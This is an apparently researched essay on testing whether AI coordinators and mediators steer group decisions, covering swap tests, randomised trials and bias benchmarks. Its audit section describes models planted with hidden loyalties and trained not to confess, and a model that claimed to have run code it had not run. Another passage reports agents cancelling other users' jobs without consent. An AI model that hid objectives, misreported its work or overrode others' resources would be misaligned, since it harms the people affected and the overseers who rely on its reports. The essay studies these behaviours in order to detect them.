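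The conflict of interest is strongest in the case Forethought cares about most, where AI developers negotiate an agreement to slow down, because the best available mediator would probably be a model that one of them had built. SpaceXAI already combines several roles in Community Notes, but volunteers there can see the notes and vote against them. Rival developers could use an older open model that all of them had tested, or a human mediator with AI assistance. Either might be slower or less capable, but that seems acceptable for such an important negotiation.

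Shared models can cause problems even when nobody has tampered with them. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups of nine agents had the same information and had to divide their requests between resources. With two of the models tested, Sol and Gemini, the groups did better when each agent also received a different number.

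| Average jobs completed out of eight | Sol | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| No number | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| Same number for the whole group | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| Different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Total demand for the most popular resource hardly changed between the last two conditions. The different numbers helped by spreading that demand more evenly between groups. With a third model, Haiku, every agent chose the same resource whatever number it received. If thousands of people used similar agents to book a doctor or choose a route, the agents could send too many of them to the same place while capacity elsewhere went unused. A little randomness may fix this with some models but not others.

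### One coordinator or many personal agents

Giving everyone a personal agent looks like a natural safeguard against a biased coordinator. The public platform *Habermolt* tested this for deliberation. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and joins discussions while they are away. The agents write and rank candidate statements, and the platform picks the winner with the Schulze method. Users can correct anything their agent has written.

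The agents' opinions were rather alike. On a measure of similarity in meaning, where 1 is identical, opinions that agents wrote without consulting the user averaged 0.745, while those written after an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without consulting the user began with the same phrase. Agents run by outside developers, presumably on a wider range of models, were just as similar. Longer notes about a user did not make an agent's opinions more distinctive. The model's own tendencies may be replacing some of the information it has about the user.

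Of the 91 people whose agents had submitted an opinion on the platform, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied with their agents' opinions, while some may never have looked at them. When users corrected their agent's notes, the change affected future discussions but not opinions the agent had already submitted elsewhere. An agent that takes part in 50 discussions saves its user a lot of time, but the user might have to find mistakes in all 50.

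Personal agents can also interfere with each other. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator that served every user with teams in which each user had a separate agent. It used 77 scenarios in four settings, all involving a scarce resource. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 in three of the settings. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible, and the third shows how often the clinic saw an urgent patient in time and rebooked the person displaced.

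| Setting | One coordinator | Separate agents that could message each other | Separate agents after a successful change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared computing budget | 64% | 30% | Better than the coordinator with 4 or 8 users, but not with 16 |
| Queue for merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 97% |
| Fully booked clinic | 84% | 71% | 95% |

In the fourth setting, group food orders and travel bookings, the coordinator honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the teams did. The agents nearly always sent the request to whichever agent placed the order, but it arrived in time in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. When the researchers reran failed cases and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, Opus 5 honoured the request 73 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent in ordinary reruns.

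The other improvements were also simple. For the computing budget, the researchers added a team leader with no jobs of its own and told it to rank everyone's jobs by value. At the clinic, they told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day instead of offering alternatives such as a waiting list. The coordinator's clinic score comes from a version without those instructions, so a coordinator given them might have kept its lead, but groups of separate agents don't always do poorly.

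These experiments measured efficiency, and the coordinator had no reason to favour anyone. A biased coordinator could have achieved a high total while consistently putting the same person's jobs last. Bad behaviour can also raise the total. With the computing budget, agents based on GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, and runs with such interference usually scored higher. Users whose jobs were cancelled might reasonably prefer a less efficient system.

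A group could give everyone a personal agent and use a coordinator only to set priorities. Paliskara and colleagues found that a leader helped even when it could only advise, so the coordinator would not need control over anyone's work. In the queue for merging code, Opus 5 agents did about as well without a leader as with one once they all knew the release manager's order of priority. A published order is much easier to check than a model's private judgment. People at the bottom of the list would at least know their position and could object before the work began.

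## How a coordinator's neutrality can be tested

A group can check a published order of priority by reading it. When an AI model makes the choices, there is no list to read, so testers have to look for bias in what it does. To do that, someone must first decide what an unbiased system would do, and there is a serious argument that no such system can exist.

### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that even the middle of the political spectrum is a position, and that doing nothing is not neutral because it helps whichever side is already stronger. Neutrality is also technically difficult because people with opinions write the training data and rate the answers, and because a model that is neutral on average can still be biased in a particular reply. They add that nobody can be sure whether an attempt at neutrality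 has succeeded, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden.

Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose eight ways developers can approximate it. One of them, uniform neutrality, requires a system to respond the same way regardless of who is asking or which side the question concerns.

The best reply to the argument that neutrality is impossible is to measure how far a coordinator moves a group's decisions from a stated baseline, such as what the group would have decided unaided. The tester does not have to show that the unaided decisions would have been neutral, just as surveyors can measure height from an agreed sea level even though height has no natural zero. Uncertainty about consequences is less of a problem across many groups, because a randomised trial can estimate the coordinator's average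 effect even though nobody knows what any one group would otherwise have decided. Hidden intentions also matter less, because a coordinator can steer a group without anyone intending it.

The argument is still partly right, because whoever picks the baseline decides what counts as steering. An operator could try several baselines and publish the most flattering result. Before running the test, the operator should therefore state the baseline and the largest shift from it that they would accept.

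### Swap tests

In a swap test, a tester runs the coordinator twice, the second time with one detail swapped that should make no difference. Suppose an AI system decides which of two projects goes first on a company board's agenda. The tester takes 100 pairs of old proposals, each with one from sales and one from research, and records which project the system puts first in each pair. The tester then swaps the department names and runs the system again. A system that ignored departments would pick the same project both times.

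Suppose the choice of project changes in 30 of the 100 pairs. In 24 of these, the system put whichever project was labelled sales first both times, and in the other 6 it did the same for research. If the changes were random, they would favour the two departments about equally, and a result at least this favourable to sales would occur less than once in 1,000 tests.

Tests of neutrality should separate bias from inconsistency, because LLMs often give different answers after trivial changes. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) ran 5,600 pairs of prompts on seven openly available models. Both prompts in a pair described the same violation of international law, but the two countries swapped roles as aggressor and target. Another LLM scored how unevenly the model treated the two countries, from 0 to 15. The controls were invented countries and real pairs without a recent conflict,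 such as France and Germany.

All seven models treated countries in conflict or political tension less evenly than the controls, but the raw scores were misleading:

| Model | Contested pairs | Controls | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.53 | 3.75 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 4.16 | 2.43 | 1.73 |

GPT-OSS-20B looks worse than the other model when only the contested pairs are considered, but most of its unevenness also appears with any two countries. Without controls, a tester would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

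Some of the unevenness came from models that engaged with only one version of a scenario. Qwen3.5-122B rejected the premise for only one of the two countries in 22.3 per cent of contested pairs. A coordinator that did this might dismiss one side's complaint as false and pass on the other's. GPT-OSS-120B had the lowest score on contested pairs, partly because it often refused both versions. Refusing both treats the two sides equally, but it would be little help to a group that needs a summary.

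Swap tests are cheap. In *Once Upon a Team*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) spent about $30 having three LLMs, all now old, make 3,000 decisions about which software developers to put on a team and what work to give them. The models were less likely to select candidates from Nigeria and candidates who used she/her pronouns, even after the researchers adjusted for signs of expertise. The study compared different people's profiles, so unmeasured differences between them could explain part of the result. An earlier study they cite avoided this problem by changing only a candidate's location, and found that this could change who was recruited.

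A tester can also reorder the inputs, but this may miss the effect of which items are judged together. To save money, operators often ask an LLM to judge many comments in one request. In *Judged in Company*, Xie and Alanwar (2026) had small open models judge the same 2,000 items in different random batches of 25. When the task was to spot harmful comments or grade short answers, moving items to new batches changed 11 to 22 per cent of decisions, although overall accuracy stayed almost the same. For somewhat larger models, the figure was 6 to 15 per cent. Reordering a batch does not reveal the whole effect, because each item keeps the same neighbours. Even when the researchers took a majority vote over nine orders, more than half of the changes remained. They recommend judging ambiguous items one at a time.

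Their result also suggests that the order check in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* could have missed some effects of comment order. The check found no consistent advantage for any part of the list of comments, but it averaged coverage over blocks of 20 positions. If a new order helped some comments and hurt others, the average could stay the same.

A swap test cannot detect steering that affects all sides alike. If a coordinator pushes every group toward a vague compromise, swapping the names will not change its behavior. Some sides are also hard to swap. For example, a complaint about wheelchair ramps makes little sense coming from a cycling club. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) also points out that changing only people's names cannot separate a demographic effect from an effect of the names themselves.

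### Randomised comparisons

Testing whether a coordinator changes real decisions requires real groups. An organisation can randomly assign the coordinator to some groups and give the others a different one or none. It then has to compare what the groups decide, not only how well they agree or how much they like the process. In the charity experiments, facilitators appeared to change where the money went, while agreement barely changed and participants preferred having them.

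Hale and Gratch (2026), in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, used a measure that could reveal this. In their experiment, a buyer and a seller argued about a basketball jersey and the bad reviews they had left each other. Some pairs had an AI mediator, some a human one and some none. Each side had 100 points divided among the things it wanted, and scored the points for those it got. The table scores two possible deals by the buyer's priorities and the average seller's.

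| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full refund, and only the buyer withdraws the review | 57 | 46 | 103 |
| No refund, both withdraw their reviews, and the seller apologises | 29 | 69 | 98 |

A mediator that moved every pair from the first deal to the second would leave the agreement rate unchanged and reduce the total by only 5 per cent, but the buyers would lose about half their points. Hale and Gratch found that the AI mediators reduced negative emotion more than the novice human mediators did. But an LLM always played the buyer, so the study can't show how an AI mediator would divide the gains between two people.

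Small shifts take very large experiments to detect. The number of independent observations needed in each arm, meaning each of the two conditions, is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / δ)²

- σ is the standard deviation of the outcome.
- δ is the smallest shift the tester wants to detect.
- 1.96 corresponds to 5 per cent significance, which means a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if the coordinator has no effect.
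- 0.84 corresponds to 80 per cent power, which means an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real shift of size δ.

Suppose the outcome is the share of a budget that goes to one option, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Detecting a 5-point shift requires an n of 2 × 7.84 × 16, or about 250.

| Shift to detect | Independent observations per arm |
|---|---|
| 10 points | about 63 |
| 5 points | about 250 |
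| 2 points | about 1,570 |
| 1 point | about 6,300 |

Members of the same group hear the same arguments and the same facilitator, so their final answers are not independent. The tester therefore multiplies the required number of people by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ is the correlation between members' final answers. If groups of three always end in full agreement, ρ is 1 and the multiplier is 3. Detecting a 5-point shift then takes 750 people per arm, or 250 groups. If ρ is 0.5, it takes about 500 people, or 167 groups.

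This makes it hard for a single organisation to check its own tool. A council with 20 committees, each making one comparable funding decision a month, would need just over two years to collect the 500 decisions required across both arms of the 5-point test, and more than 50 years for the 1-point test. These figures are optimistic because the same committee members decide every month, so their decisions are not independent. After one year the council could reliably detect only a shift of about 7 points or more, so finding nothing would be weak evidence that its tool was neutral. Even a 1-point shift in a £10 million budget would move £100,000.

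The council could get more from its data by having each committee work both with and without the coordinator, as Parisi and colleagues did with their groups. If a committee's results under the two conditions correlated at 0.5, about 125 committees that each decided twice could replace the 500 separate decisions, but that is still far more than 20. Pooling results across councils would be better. About 50 such councils using the same tool could run the 1-point test in a year, and the supplier is the obvious organisation to arrange it.

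Simulating groups is a cheaper first check. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) describes simulations in which groups discuss 50 statements with or without an LLM. The researchers compare the average opinions in the last round and record the size of each difference but not its direction, so random variation alone would appear as an effect. A council checking for favouritism would need to record the direction too. Simulated residents may also react differently from real ones, so this method is better for finding problems than for ruling them out.

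Averages can hide steering whose direction varies from group to group. If a facilitator always sides with the chair, it will raise some budgets and cut others, and the average may not change. To detect this, the tester would have to record each chair's preference beforehand and measure whether decisions moved toward it.

Some coordinators already make choices by lottery, such as when assigning conference reviewers. Their operators can use existing records to estimate the effect of a different rule.

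### Rerunning open code on open data

If an operator publishes its code and data, as X does for the scoring of Community Notes, anyone with the skills can recompute the results and find errors or secret changes to the calculation. A tester can also change one rule, such as the threshold for publishing a note, and count how many decisions would change. But the data will not include options that the system discarded before the records began, and rerunning a biased rule will reproduce its bias.

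An exact rerun may be impossible when an LLM makes the judgments. The supplier may have withdrawn that version of the model. Xie and Alanwar note that, even with random choice turned off, tiny numerical differences can change an answer when a computer processes many requests together. Saving every output lets others check the calculations without running a model. Abboud and colleagues released all the responses and scores, and recorded the exact version of each model.

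*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* argues that the part of the Habermas Machine that predicts members' rankings should be equally accurate for everyone. If the operator saved each prediction alongside the member's real ranking, an outsider could check this by comparing the error rates for native speakers with those for other members.

Published code does not prove that the operator used it, although secure hardware can help to show this.

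### Even-handedness tests of AI models

AI companies now publish tests of how their models handle politics. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions, which cover 100 topics from five political angles each. An LLM grades the answers for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the model's own or covering only one side. The GPT-5 models scored about 30 per cent lower for bias than earlier models. Emotionally charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most.

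OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The figure is low partly because most conversations are not about politics. If one response in 100 were political, the estimate would be consistent with bias in up to 1 per cent of political responses.

Anthropic tests its models' neutrality with pairs of prompts from opposing political positions. A model loses marks if, for example, it defends one position at length and gives the other a single sentence. *An update on our election safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) reports scores of 95 per cent for Opus 4.7 and 96 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The company has published its method and questions, so outsiders can repeat the test.

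These scores depend on the grader. Anthropic checked its Claude graders by having GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts, and their scores differed most for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer sounded helpful but did not engage with the request. AI companies also have political reasons to want good scores. Anthropic released its test while the Trump administration was campaigning against "woke AI", as Fortune (2025) reported. The company acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or way to measure it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025).

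A model that does well on these tests may still steer a group. The test questions concern national politics, while a committee may disagree about where to put a playground. A facilitator also chooses whom to prompt, which figures to repeat and when to sum up, and a grader who reads one answer sees none of these choices. Small pushes can also add up. If each of ten messages moves a group 5 per cent of the remaining way toward one option, together they cover about 40 per cent of the distance, though no single message looks unbalanced. Giving opposing positions equal space also favours the smaller side if neutrality means treating members equally.

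The finished product may also behave differently from the model the company tested. Anthropic includes instructions on political neutrality in its Claude app, but a firm that builds a meeting tool on the same model writes its own instructions. OpenAI's test excluded web search, which a coordinator might use to choose a group's background reading. A buyer should therefore ask for tests of the complete tool in full-length discussions.

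### Audits for hidden objectives

A model may favour someone only in rare situations that none of these tests include. To learn how well auditors can find such behaviour, researchers plant it in a model and see whether an auditor who hasn't been told what it is can identify it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) created 56 such models. Some had a secret geopolitical loyalty, and all were trained not to confess. An AI auditor questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour.

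At least one of ten guesses was correct in about 36 per cent of runs when the auditor could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best additional tool. Results varied greatly between behaviours and also depended on how the researchers had planted them. With chat alone, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64. The auditor was a small model from 2025, and a newer one might well do better. But this auditor had been told that there was something to find, and in a real audit somebody would have to investigate all ten guesses.

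A clean audit is useful but limited evidence. Suppose a group thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that its AI mediator has a hidden loyalty. If an audit would find a hidden loyalty 58 per cent of the time when one exists, and never raised a false alarm, a clean result would reduce that chance to about 4.5 per cent.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, describe a more sensitive method. They first tried ten elicitation methods, none of which distinguished five models with a hidden behaviour from five without one. They then briefly trained a small part of each model on open examples of the suspected behaviour. The models that already had the behaviour learned to show it more readily than the others did. The auditor must guess what the behaviour is and have permission to train the model, but does not need to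 know what triggers the behaviour. The researchers have not yet compared their method with others in a realistic audit.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that tools that find planted behaviours may miss those that arise naturally. Kane and colleagues did detect two that nobody had planted, including one model's habit of claiming to have run code when it had not. This is encouraging, but other researchers had already discovered both, so Kane and colleagues knew what to look for.

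### Who can run the tests

| Test | What the tester needs | Who can usually run it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap test | Repeated runs with chosen inputs | The operator, and anyone else with access to the tool |
| Randomised comparison | Control over which groups use the coordinator, and records of their decisions | The operator, large customers, and researchers who work with them |
| Rerun of code and data | Published code, data and settings | Anyone with the technical skill |
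| Even-handedness test | Access to the model and a set of questions | Anyone, if the model is publicly available |
| Audit for hidden objectives | Extended access to the model, and permission to train it for some methods | The model's developer and auditors it admits, or anyone if the model is open |

Members of a group can rarely run a full test by themselves. Two of them could submit the same comment under different names, but a single difference in how the coordinator treats them might be random. They can do more by pooling their records. EU rules will help platform workers do this by letting them have their data sent to a researcher.

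Operators can run most of these tests but have a reason to publish only the good results. Committing to a standard in advance makes selective reporting harder. Xie and Alanwar, for example, fixed three pass-or-fail criteria before their main experiments. An operator could give similar criteria to an independent researcher before testing and agree to publish the result either way.

Regulators are in the best position to obtain records that an operator would rather keep private, if the law gives them that power. They could also combine data from many customers of one supplier, which would make small shifts detectable. Where no regulator does this, a large customer can require its purchase contract to include a test copy of the coordinator, with the same model and instructions as the live version, and the right to give that copy to an auditor of its choice.
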